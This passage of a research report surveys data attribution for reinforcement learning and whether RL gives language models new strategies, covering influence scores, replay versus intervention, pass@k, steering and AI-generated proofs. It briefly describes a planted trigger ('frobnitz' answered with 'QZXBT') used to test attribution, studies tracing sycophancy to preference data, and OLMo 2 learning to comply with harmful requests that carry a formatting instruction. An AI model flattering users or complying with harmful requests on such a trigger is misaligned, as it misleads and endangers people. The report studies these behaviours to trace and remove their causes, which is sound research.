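| Those labeled as stating the answer | 12% |

A text search was much better than TRAK at finding the texts that state the answer, but removing those texts harmed the model's performance much less than removing the texts TRAK picked. The model may have combined facts from other texts or learned a pattern. Park and colleagues suggest, for example, that a text about Bulgarians could teach it that people from Korea are called Koreans. So even when a person could have learned the answer from a matching text, the model may have learned it another way.

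*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) applied influence functions to two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and 2.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of their pretraining text. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and these documents differed from question to question. For simple mathematical problems, the most influential documents usually did not contain the answer. Many of them demonstrated a method, such as a formula or a piece of code, and the same documents tended to influence many problems of the same type.

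So a model can learn a method from human examples and use it to produce a solution that nobody wrote down, like the agent that worked out the move from nine counters. However, Ruis and colleagues examined only a small part of the pretraining text, so the answers may have been in the rest. Retraining models of this size to check the estimates would also be very expensive.

More recent work tries to trace a model's habits rather than its individual answers. Nautiyal (2026) summarizes two such studies in *Which Rollout Taught It That?* Blank and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users, in data about which answers people prefer. They found it spread so widely that filtering it out would mean removing much of the dataset. Vetter and colleagues (2026) linked broadly harmful behavior to documents that activate certain "persona" features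 inside a model, but they showed only a correlation.

### What would the scores mean for a strategy's origin?

A few demonstrations with high scores are good evidence that the imitating policy learned a strategy from people, especially if retraining without those demonstrations removes the strategy. The Seaquest results suggest that a necessary control is to retrain without the same number of randomly chosen demonstrations.

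If every demonstration has a high score, the agent may just need all of them to play competently. Removing any one would then make it play worse in general, not just at the strategy. Researchers can check this by computing scores for ordinary actions in the same games. If those scores are equally high, the high scores are not specific to the strategy.

Low scores for every demonstration are the result most easily mistaken for evidence that the agent found the strategy itself. They could equally mean that many demonstrations each contributed a little, that each demonstration had near-copies that could replace it, or that the method failed. For example, a plan made of twenty common moves could depend on thousands of human games, even if no single game contains the plan or has a noticeable effect alone.

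Adding up the scores can reveal some of this diffuse influence. In the idealized version of TracIn, the scores of all the training examples add up exactly to the fall in the loss on the chosen action. A researcher could therefore add up the scores of all games that contain a certain part of the plan, even if each score is tiny. This does not help when every score is zero because the agent needs only one of several interchangeable games, as with the trick that appeared in three. In that case, researchers have to remove the whole group and retrain. If the retrained agent still uses the strategy, they can remove larger groups until they either find the human games it depends on or have trained a from-scratch twin.

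## What changes when the agent produces its own training data?

Once an agent learns from its own games, leaving out a human demonstration also changes the data the agent collects later. Without that demonstration, the agent might make different moves in its first practice games, learn different things from them, and then play later games differently too. By the end of training, few of its practice games might match those it would have played with the demonstration included.

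### An example with two rounds

Rege studies this problem in a very small game called a bandit, after the slot machine. An agent pulls one of two levers, A or B, and may get a reward of 1. Its policy is a single number p, the probability of pulling A. After a reward, the agent changes p by this rule:

log [p / (1 − p)] rises by η/p if the agent pulled A, and falls by η/(1 − p) if it pulled B

Here η sets the step size. Dividing by the probability of the pull gives rare actions a larger step, to make up for how seldom the agent tries them. If a pull earns no reward, the step is zero.

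Suppose the agent starts with p at 1/4, pulls lever A and gets a reward. With η at (log 3)/4, the update raises p to 1/2. In the second round, η is 1.5 and both levers always give a reward. We can find out how much the first reward contributed to the agent's final preference for A by cancelling the first update, so that the agent enters the second round with p still at 1/4.

| Second pull | Final p with the first update | Final p without it |
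|---|---|---|
| A | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| B | 4.7% | 4.3% |

The altered agent ends up with a higher p after pulling A because it was less likely to choose A and so took a larger step.

In what Rege calls replay, the later data stay fixed. The original agent was equally likely to pull A or B in the second round, so its final p averages 50 percent. If the altered agent learns from those same pulls, its final p averages 51.8 percent. By this measure, the first reward slightly weakened the agent's preference for A.

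In an intervention, the altered agent collects new data. It pulls A only a quarter of the time, so its final p averages 28.1 percent. By this measure, the first reward raised the final p by 22 percentage points.

Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs when the weight of the first update changes slightly. The proof uses the same first round, any η above 1 in the second round, and a lever B that gives a reward almost every time. Canceling the update completely, as in the table, also gives opposite signs. In the main text, Rege instead attributes the reversal to a first pull that gives no reward and so pushes the agent toward the better lever. That explanation doesn't fit this agent, because a pull without a reward leaves its policy unchanged.

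### When are the training records enough?

Rerunning the training for every example would be expensive, but Rege proves that researchers cannot, in general, calculate the effect of an intervention from the records of the original run instead. This is true even if they know how likely every continuation of the original run was and what the altered agent would have learned from each.

The proof uses environments that look identical during the original run. In each, a coin flip in the second round determines the final result. The coin is fair for the original agent, but for the altered agent the chance of heads might be 88 percent in one environment and 12 percent in another. Replay finds no effect in either, because the same flip always gives the same result. The original records don't show what the chance of heads would have been for a different agent.

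The records can be enough if the agent influences later data only through its actions, and not through some unknown effect of its internal state on the environment. Researchers also need to know the learning rule and the agent's action probabilities, and to be able to score the final agent from the records. The original agent must also have had some chance of doing everything the altered agent might do.

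Under these conditions, researchers can reweight the original data. In the bandit, the altered agent pulls A half as often as the original and B 1.5 times as often, so its average final p is

½ × 0.5 × 99.3% + ½ × 1.5 × 4.3% = 28.1%

This matches the intervention without a single new pull.

Self-play can meet the condition about actions because the opponent is a copy of the agent, so its action probabilities are also known. The condition fails if designers test saved copies outside the recorded games and change the training based on the results.

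Even when all the conditions hold, reweighting is hard to use for a long training run. The weights multiply with every action. If the altered agent is 1.1 times as likely to take each of 100 actions, that sequence gets a weight of about 14,000, so a few records can dominate the estimate. The calculation also averages over many ways training could have continued, and a single run supplies only one.

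Rege also shows that replay approximates intervention well in the bandit if the steps are small and the agent keeps trying both levers. The gap between the two then shrinks with the square of the step size. But the upper bound on the gap grows with 1/c³, where c is the lowest probability that either lever has during training, so the guarantee weakens quickly for rare actions. The bound is far too loose to be useful for an action that the agent takes once in 10,000 times, and human examples often matter most for such actions.

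### How can human examples guide an agent's practice?

A human demonstration may matter mainly because it leads the agent to practice something. Suppose an agent would never build air units without human demonstrations, but it copies a plan that includes them and uses that plan in 2 percent of its games. Over a million practice games, it plays 20,000 with air units and learns to use them better than any person.

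A replay would remove the demonstrations but keep those 20,000 games. The altered agent could still learn how to use air units from the games, so the demonstrations would get almost no credit. In an intervention, the altered agent would never play such games, so the demonstrations would get all the credit. Both are correct answers to different questions. Replay tests whether the agent needed the demonstrations as lessons once it had the practice games, while intervention tests whether it would have played those games without the demonstrations.

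An intervention that removes all the demonstrations, and everything built from them, is the same as training a from-scratch twin.

Suppose now that the finished agent uses air units in 80 percent of its games. Imitation without practice would give 2 percent, and practice without imitation would give zero. There are several ways to divide the 80 points:

| Way of assigning credit | Demonstrations | Practice |
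|---|---|---|
| Start with demonstrations, then add practice | 2 | 78 |
| Start with practice, then add demonstrations | 80 | 0 |
| Average of those two orders | 41 | 39 |
| Remove each from the full training | 80 | 78 |

The average, known as the Shapley value, has the advantage that its parts add up to 80. But it would be misleading to call the strategy "51 percent human" without saying which rule for sharing credit produced that number.

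It would be more informative to measure the two effects separately, with several runs of each of these kinds of training:

- **Normal training,** with demonstrations and new practice games.
- **Replay,** without demonstrations, on the stored practice games from normal training.
- **Intervention,** without demonstrations, with new practice games.
- **A control for replay,** with demonstrations, on the stored games.

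The control is necessary because an agent can learn badly from games that another agent played, whether or not it has seen demonstrations. If the strategy appears in the control and the replay but not in the intervention, the demonstrations mattered because they guided the agent's practice. If it appears in the control but not in the replay, the agent also needed to learn from the demonstrations directly.

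### What do practical methods estimate?

Researchers have developed methods that need less computation for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. In each round of PPO, the agent collects a batch of experience, trains on it for several steps and then discards it.

In *A Snapshot of Influence*, Yuzheng Hu and colleagues examine one training round at a time, so their calculation leaves out data from later rounds. They use TracIn's gradient products to estimate how much each record in the round's batch pushed the agent toward a chosen action or higher rewards. The closest counterfactual is how the agent would have turned out at the end of that round without that record, but the researchers acknowledge that their method "lacks a clear counterfactual interpretation".

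To test the scores, they removed the records that seemed to reduce the agent's reward and repeated the round from the same starting weights. The agent consistently did better, which is good evidence that the scores can find harmful records. But this doesn't test the scores for particular actions, which a researcher would need to trace a strategy.

Their results for a driving simulator show why examining a single round can miss a habit's origin. The agent learned to slow down when it was close behind another car. Early in training, the most influential records were ones in which slowing down had seemed to work well or other actions had seemed to work badly, regardless of the traffic. Later, they came from similar situations. By the end, nearly all the influence scores were close to zero. Someone who examined only the last rounds would find no source for the habit, because the agent had learned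 it much earlier.

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, follow a record's effects over several rounds. Their counterfactual removes the record from one training step and then lets the altered agent continue, including any changes in the data it collects. This is the intervention in Rege's sense. They estimate it without retraining by tracking a small change in the network's weights:

change after a step = A × (change before the step) + B × (change at the start of the round)

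The matrix A describes how altered weights respond to the same data (the optimization effect), and the matrix B describes how an altered policy collects different data (the sampling effect). Setting B to zero turns the estimate into a replay.

Whether a record helps or harms the agent can depend on how many rounds are counted. In a game about landing a spacecraft, Liu and colleagues found records that seemed harmful within one round but helped the agent in the long run.

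The method was tested on two simulated robots by removing groups of records, retraining the agent over two consecutive rounds with newly collected data, and comparing the results with the method's predictions. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for TracIn, so the method predicts better than TracIn but still only roughly.

Leaving out the sampling effect hardly changed these correlations. But the test had only two rounds, so the altered agent had just one round to collect different data. The researchers' mathematical argument for leaving out the effect also assumes that the training steps shrink quickly in later rounds. They warn that the effect may be larger in other settings. It would be larger for a demonstration that introduces an agent to air units, since nearly all of the demonstration's influence comes through the games the agent plays later.

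The practical tool for filtering data reduced the new experience that agents needed by an average of 43 percent, which makes it useful for faster training. But it leaves out the sampling effect and looks at most five rounds ahead, so it could badly underestimate how much a strategy depends on human examples.

### What happened when a researcher planted a behavior?

Nautiyal tested attribution on a behavior with a known cause, training a language model with 1.5 billion weights to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with another, "QZXBT". The model trained for 200 steps on ten supervised examples of this response, then for 1,000 steps with reinforcement learning. During the first 200 reinforcement learning steps, about half of its answers could earn a bonus for containing QZXBT.

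Nautiyal reports that the setup needed the examples, presumably because without them the model would never have written QZXBT and earned the bonus. After training, the model gave the planted response to 100, 40 and 70 percent of 20 test prompts in three runs that differed only in random seed.

An attribution method should identify the answers that received the bonus. Nautiyal had several methods pick as many answers as had received it, and measured the share of correct picks:

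| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best method aimed at the behavior | 40.4% | 39.2% | 42.1% |
| Size of the gradient alone | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Recent answers only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

The targeted methods did more than four times as well as chance, but ranking by gradient size (second row) did about as well without using any information about QZXBT. The training method compares four answers to the same prompt, and the model learns only if their rewards differ. The bonus creates such differences, so it also creates large gradients. The targeted methods had mostly found the steps in which the model learned something, and did not identify which answers had taught it the behavior. Among early steps with nonzero gradients, every method was within about 3 percentage points of chance.

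These scores used one gradient for all the answers in a step, so they could not distinguish one answer from another. Nautiyal therefore also sampled new answers from a saved copy of the model and calculated a gradient for each. Most of these answers now contained QZXBT, and the few that did not were unusual for the model in other ways. As a result, the model's probability for an answer predicted whether it contained QZXBT at least as well as the gradients did.

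With this corrected, the results varied from run to run. The scores below show how often a method ranked an answer with QZXBT above one without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the gradient | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.74 |

In the first run, only the size of the gradient was informative, and in the second, only its direction. Generating a new set of answers from the same model in the second run lowered the score for direction from 0.62 to 0.53, which is not clearly better than guessing. A researcher with only one run and one set of answers could have reported either success or failure.

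In a closely matched earlier setup, where the bonus applied throughout training, Nautiyal removed the answers that had received the bonus and retrained the model. The share of test prompts with the planted response fell by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 in three runs. Removing the same number of random other answers changed the share by 0.00 in every run. The bonus answers therefore helped cause the planted response, even though the gradient methods could not reliably find them.

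They were not the only cause, since the model still gave the planted response about 65 percent of the time without them in the first of these retraining tests. Nautiyal attributes this to the supervised examples. It is unclear from Nautiyal's description whether the retrained model learned from the remaining stored answers, which would be a replay, or wrote new ones, which would be an intervention. How to interpret the numbers could depend on which it did.

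One independent researcher did this work, with one small model and one planted word. With 20 test prompts, a fall of 0.15 amounts to only three prompts. The problem with gradient size may also be specific to training methods that compare answers in groups. Still, the conditions favored attribution, because the behavior was easy to recognize and the researcher knew its cause. Strategies in StarCraft or mathematics would probably be harder to trace.

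Nautiyal got a more encouraging result when looking only at the gradient for the planted word instead of the whole answer. This gradient pointed toward the behavior in all three runs, so scoring individual words or actions may work better than scoring whole answers or games.

### Can probes find the data behind a new behavior?

Probes can be used instead of gradients. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri traced a harmful behavior that appeared late in the training of OLMo 2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. The model had learned to refuse harmful requests, but after training on pairs of answers with one marked as better, it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit.

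They traced the behavior in four steps:

1. Find 150 prompts that the model refused before this training and complied with afterward.
2. For each prompt, subtract the average activations for the old answer from those for the new one. The average of these differences represents the behavior.
3. For each training pair, subtract the average activations for the worse answer from those for the better one.
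4. Rank the pairs by how closely their difference points in the same direction as the behavior.

The highest-ranked pairs were mostly harmful requests where the "better" answer complied and the "worse" one refused. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63 percent, while swapping their labels reduced it by 78 percent. The probe did better than a gradient method and a language model acting as a judge, except when the researchers removed only a few pairs. The probe took about 12 GPU-hours, compared with 128 for the gradient method.

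*Concept Influence* (2026) helps explain why such a simple method can work. It shows that basic probe-based attribution approximates a version of influence functions, performs about as well, and runs more than ten times faster.

The retraining makes this good evidence that the pairs caused the behavior. But the model learned from a fixed set of answers, so replay and intervention are the same in this experiment. In reinforcement learning, the altered model would write new answers after every change to the data, and some of them could teach it the behavior again. A probe could rank the new answers too, but researchers would have to repeat the reinforcement learning to see whether removing the original answers had a lasting effect.

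The experiment also shows how hard it can be to trace a behavior back to people. Twenty language models wrote the answers in the training pairs, and another model graded them. Xiao and Aranguri reduced the behavior by 84 percent by removing every pair that involved any of four of the 20 models. But each of their ranking methods picked a different set of four, so the result doesn't identify those models as the only source. Those models had also learned from human text, and researchers would need each model's training data to find out whether the behavior began there.

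## Does reinforcement learning give language models new strategies?

Large language models first learn by predicting text, most of it written by people. Developers then train many of them with reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems, rewarding each correct answer. Afterward, the models solve many more problems, and they often check their work, backtrack and try another approach. Reinforcement learning may have taught them these strategies, or it may only have made them use ones they had already learned from people.

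In Go, researchers could compare AlphaGo with AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, but no language model has a counterpart of comparable ability trained without human text. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts, so it would practically never receive a reward to learn from. Researchers instead compare the finished model with its base model, the copy saved after pretraining on text and before reinforcement learning.

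This comparison shows what reinforcement learning added, but a strategy missing from the base model may still depend on human text. In the same way, the winning move from nine counters could depend on the copied trick of leaving four.

### What does pass@k measure?

A base model may know how to solve a problem but rarely do so, so researchers let it try many times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is correct with probability p, then

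pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

For example, if a model has a 0.001 probability of finding a solution on each attempt, one attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,024 attempts will include at least one success about 64 percent of the time.

A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its problems, and it can rank two models differently at different values of k. This happens, for example, when model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 1 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt.

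| Attempts per problem | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 32 | 50% | 28% |
| 128 | 50% | 72% |
| 1,024 | 50% | 99.997% |

Model A is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but model B can solve more problems. If reinforcement learning had turned B, the base model, into A, it would have made some of B's solutions reliable and removed the others.

### Do base models catch up when they get more attempts?

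Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) with versions that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning. The tests included grade-school word problems, university-level science questions and AIME 2024, a math contest for strong American high school students.

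The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. Programming problems and questions about images gave similar results. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could.

Yue and colleagues also ran their own training with six reinforcement learning algorithms, which all gave similar results. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell. Trained models give less varied answers, which partly explains the fall. But when the researchers made a trained model's sampling more random to match the variety of its base model, the base model still did better at large k.

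Pass@k can detect abilities that a model gains after pretraining. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained to imitate the written solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. The imitating model beat its own base model by a wide margin at every k they tried. The reinforcement learning runs they studied mostly didn't produce new abilities.

Their further claim, that every line of reasoning in the trained models already existed in the base models, has weaker support. They sampled answers to two AIME problems and measured how well the base model could predict them, using perplexity:

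perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token))

P(token) is the probability the base model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. The trained model's answers had perplexities as low as those of the base model's most typical answers.

However, one surprising step may barely change the average over a long answer. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and the solution depends on one token that the base model would choose one time in a million. That token adds only 13.8/1,000 to the average negative log-probability, which raises the perplexity by 1.4 percent. A solution with a new idea in the middle could therefore have an ordinary perplexity.

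Pass@k also measures whether a model solves a problem, not how. If a base model solves a geometry problem by a long calculation once in 500 attempts, and the trained model solves it by a symmetry argument, their pass@1,024 scores on that problem will be nearly the same.

### What happens when researchers control the pretraining data?

Nobody can search all of a commercial model's training text for every possible version of a strategy. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language whose rules they wrote.

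In this language, certain strings of letters can shrink to a single letter. For example, "ae" can become "c", and "bc" can become "a". The pretraining data contained long chains of these replacements and their reverses, always applied one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, the model then had to shrink a long string to one letter. It received a reward of 1 for a correct final letter in the right format and 0 otherwise.

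Answers were limited to 256 tokens, which was enough to solve problems at the first of five difficulty levels one rule at a time. Harder problems took too many steps, so the model had to find shortcuts that weren't in its pretraining data. It could go from "bae" straight to "a", which combines the two rules above, or apply two unrelated rules in one step.

The base model got 1,024 attempts at each of 16 problems per level:

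| Difficulty | Problems the base model solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 2 | 18.75% |
| 3 | 6.25% |
| 4 | 0% |
| 5 | 0% |

After reinforcement learning, the model could reliably solve even the hardest problems within 16 attempts. It first got better at using single rules. Valid combinations of consecutive rules started to become more common after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered single rules.

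Practice alone doesn't explain the improvement. Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate its own successful answers. It improved faster at first, then stopped improving, and it kept taking invalid shortcuts. Imitation copies everything in a successful answer, including mistakes that happened to do no harm. The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same problem. For any feature of an answer, such as a particular shortcut, its effect is proportional to

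(share of correct answers with the feature) − (share of wrong answers with the feature)

Suppose a model gives eight answers, two correct and six wrong, and an invalid step appears in one of the correct answers and five of the wrong ones. Imitation makes this step more common, because a successful answer contains it. In GRPO, the difference between the step's rate in correct answers and its rate in wrong ones is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so the step becomes rarer.

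By this report's definitions, the shortcuts are novel, because the researchers know that they were absent from the pretraining data. They are also inherited, because they combine rules that the model could have learned only from that data. Abdulsalam and colleagues found that whether reinforcement learning produced the shortcuts depended on how the pretraining data arranged the rules.

The researchers got a similar result with a real language model, Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logic circuits. After training, it found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. It also used its shortcuts with new variables. But Qwen3-4B's pretraining text probably included a good deal about logic, so this experiment can't show that the shortcuts were absent from that text.

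Abdulsalam and colleagues cite other reports of discoveries. ProRL (2025) argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied how reinforcement learning combines skills in an artificial task.

However, reinforcement learning doesn't always produce new strategies in experiments that control the pretraining data. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned several solution strategies during pretraining, and reinforcement learning then amplified the most accurate of them until the model settled on it.

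### How much text does a model need before reinforcement learning works?

Another way to approximate a from-scratch twin is to start reinforcement learning earlier. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and saved copies during training. They then trained these copies with reinforcement learning on grade-school math problems.

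In a copy trained on only 4 billion tokens, pass@1 rose from about 2 percent to about 18 percent, and pass@32 also rose substantially. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32 in a copy that the researchers had first trained to imitate worked solutions. They suggest that imitation, not reinforcement learning, limits a model's exploration.

That can't fully explain the results of Yue and colleagues, whose mathematics models also went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A likelier reason for the difference is that Bansal and colleagues stopped at k = 32, while the base models in the earlier study often needed more attempts than that to catch up.

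Amplification alone can also increase pass@32. If a model already solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts, its pass@32 is 28 percent. Raising the success rate to 10 percent raises pass@32 to 97 percent, without any new strategy.

The figures for the earliest copies are also somewhat optimistic, because Bansal and colleagues report only the runs that worked. With some random seeds, reinforcement learning did not improve these copies at all.

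The results on harder, competition-style problems give better evidence of human influence. Reinforcement learning helped less on these problems, and starting with a model four times as large did not increase the gain much. Adding 10 billion tokens of text heavy in math and reasoning to the pretraining data increased it substantially. Although the model found its own solutions during reinforcement learning, how much it could find depended on its pretraining data.

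### Can both sides be right?

The evidence for amplification and discovery is easier to reconcile if new strategies are combinations of old steps. Suppose a problem requires five shortcuts, and the base model takes each one independently with probability 0.05. It will take all five about once in 3.2 million attempts, so its pass@1,024 is about 0.03 percent. On easier problems that need only one shortcut, the model will still be rewarded for taking it about once in 20 attempts. If training on these easier problems raises each probability to 0.9, the model will solve the hard problem in 59 percent of attempts.

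In this example, reinforcement learning made every step more likely and produced a solution that the base model would almost never have found. The result counts as a new strategy if "strategy" means the whole plan, but not if it means the individual steps. Similarly, the formula for the KL penalty implied that an agent playing a game could reach a new long plan much more easily than a move people never play.

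Several features of the experiments can also make one side look stronger than it is.

Guessing helps base models at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 0.001 chance of being right on each attempt and would score 64 percent at k = 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked for guessing by reading the base model's reasoning. Among the AIME problems it solved in less than 5 percent of attempts, six had reasoning clear enough to judge, and the model produced a correct argument for five of them. Among the hardest grade-school problems it could solve, it produced a correct argument for 24 of 25. Guessing therefore explains only a small part of their results, and it can hardly explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

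**A limited number of attempts** can make a rare strategy look absent. If a model fails all 1,024 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be about 0.3 percent. Reinforcement learning samples far more answers. Yue and colleagues used batches of 128 problems with eight answers each, or 1,024 answers per batch, so 1,000 batches would contain about a million. A strategy that appears in one answer in 100,000 would occur about ten times in a million, and training could reward it.

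**Contamination**, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the pretraining text, can produce misleading evidence for either side. A base model trained on a solution may reproduce it once in several hundred attempts, which looks like evidence that it already had the strategy. Reinforcement learning could also make a memorized solution easier to retrieve, which would look like a discovery if the base model had failed at every k tried. Yue and colleagues used programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, whose solutions were less likely to be in the pretraining text than those of older problems. The artificial language rules out contamination.

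The length of training matters because discoveries may come late. If Abdulsalam and colleagues had stopped after 5,000 iterations, they would have seen a model that had mainly improved at using the rules it had read. But more training isn't always enough. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, pass@256 kept falling as training continued. The choice of problems may matter as much as the number of steps, because a model that always fails receives no reward to learn from. In the artificial language, 60 percent of the practice problems came from the easiest level.

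### Does steering show that the base model already had the strategy?

Researchers can also look for particular habits instead of counting solved problems. Gandhi and colleagues (2025) identified four habits that expert problem solvers share with strong language models: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the goal (as described in Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*).

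Base models show some of these habits before any reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues looked through 2,048 answers to each of the hardest AIME problems and found correct base model answers in which the model reasoned at length and reflected on its own steps. *Select and Improve* cites similar evidence that "aha moments", in which a model notices a mistake or a better approach, occur in base models. Reinforcement learning amplifies these moments by making them more common.

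Venhoff and colleagues went further and tested whether a base model would reason well if something told it when to use each habit. They built a hybrid in three steps:

1. They recorded a reasoning model's activations as it wrote each sentence of its solutions, and trained a small network to sort the sentences into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result.
2. For each category, they found a steering vector, a list of numbers that they could add to the base model's activations to make it write that kind of sentence.
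3. They let the base model write a solution. Wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, its activations selected a category, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

They measured how much of the gap in accuracy the hybrid closed:

recovery = (hybrid − base model) / (reasoning model − base model)

The clearest comparison is between two reasoning models built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, one trained with reinforcement learning and the other trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written solutions.

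| Test | Later training | Base model | Hybrid | Reasoning model | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school problems | Reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| Grade-school problems | Imitation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| Competition problems | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Competition problems | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |

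Average recovery was about 76 percent for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11 percent for the four models trained by imitation, although the figures in their table average about 8 percent. Replacing the vectors with random ones made the hybrid worse than the base model, and choosing categories at random reduced recovery to between 20 and 28 percent.

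Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has. Their work is good evidence that the base model could carry out many of the necessary steps. But knowing when to do something can be the whole strategy. In the game with ten counters, every café customer knows how to take two, and the strategy is to do so when there are ten.

The hybrid also gets a lot of help from the reasoning model, which runs throughout and determines where to intervene and which category to use. Venhoff and colleagues point out that they steer only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens in the models trained by reinforcement learning, too few to dictate the answer. But steering 10 percent of a 500-token solution means 50 interventions, and 50 choices among 15 categories could carry almost 200 bits of information. The categories probably don't encode the answer,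 but 50 well-timed hints to check a step or try another approach would help a human student a great deal.

For the two larger models trained by reinforcement learning, the hybrids closed only about 50 to 60 percent of the gap on competition problems. The remaining gap is also ambiguous, because reinforcement learning may have built new abilities in these models, or the steering vectors may have been too crude to bring out existing ones. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the low recovery for imitation has the same two possible explanations.

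Successful steering also doesn't show that a habit came from people. A base model might learn to backtrack from human examples of backtracking, or from something more general about predicting text. Researchers could test this by pretraining two small models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with every example of backtracking removed. Data attribution could help find the documents to remove. If steering produced backtracking equally well in both models, the habit would not depend on those examples.

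### Is an AI-generated proof evidence of a new strategy?

Language models have now proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so these proofs can't have been in the human record. But a model can prove a new theorem by combining known ideas, and even a completely new idea doesn't show that reinforcement learning taught the model how to find it.

A good example is the minimum spanning tree problem, in which the task is to find the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, given the cost of each link. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. Their algorithm's running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that computer scientists already had a linear-time algorithm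 that used random choices, and one without randomness that was extremely close to linear. Finding a linear-time algorithm without randomness had been a major open problem for decades.

The result is certainly new, but at least one important component is older. According to *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026), Khanna and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons between link costs needs to grow only linearly. Pettie and Ramachandran had already published the method that turns this into a linear running time. The proof apparently also contains new components. Zadeh adapts one of them, the "Find and Project certificate", for an algorithm that needs fewer than 5.824 comparisons per link.

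Khanna and colleagues wrote that the paper's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra) and that they verified and simplified the work themselves. So the ideas came from the model and not from its users, but we can't tell from this whether the model could have had them before reinforcement learning.

Mathematicians have analyzed the components of another AI proof in more detail. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets of points with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, for some fixed ε above zero. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, traced where its ideas came from:

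| Part of the proof | Known before? |
|---|---|
| Treating a square grid of points as a system of numbers | Yes, this is one way to see Erdős's own construction |
| Infinite sequences of larger number systems with the right properties | Yes, from work by Golod and Shafarevich |
| A counting argument that produces suitable numbers | Partly, it resembles one by Ellenberg and Venkatesh |
| Using ever larger number systems to place points in the plane | No, this was a new ingredient |

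Most of the components therefore came from human mathematics, and much of the novelty lies in how the model combined them. The chess concept that combined a familiar way of weakening the king with a long-term queen sacrifice was novel in the same sense.

Other AI proofs seem to contain stranger components. In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, wrote in messages published by Aaronson on *Shtetl-Optimized* that the proof introduces "a completely new bizarre code" unlike the ones researchers normally use. This was a first reaction to a paper that Moshkovitz found almost unreadable, but an expert is well placed to recognize a familiar construction.

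Whether reinforcement learning taught the model a strategy is a separate question, and the strategy may be more general than any component of a proof. Thomas Bloom, one of the mathematicians who studied the unit distance proof, suggests that people missed it because it was unlikely that anyone would try seriously to disprove a conjecture most experts believed, spend a long time on an approach that looked unpromising, and also know the relevant number theory. The model could have learned the number theory from human text. Its persistence with unlikely approaches could have come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct answer even if the approach seemed implausible at first.

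Timothy Gowers, another of the mathematicians, proposes an idea that could help test this. He suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and a later one might be to try a sequence of ever larger number systems.

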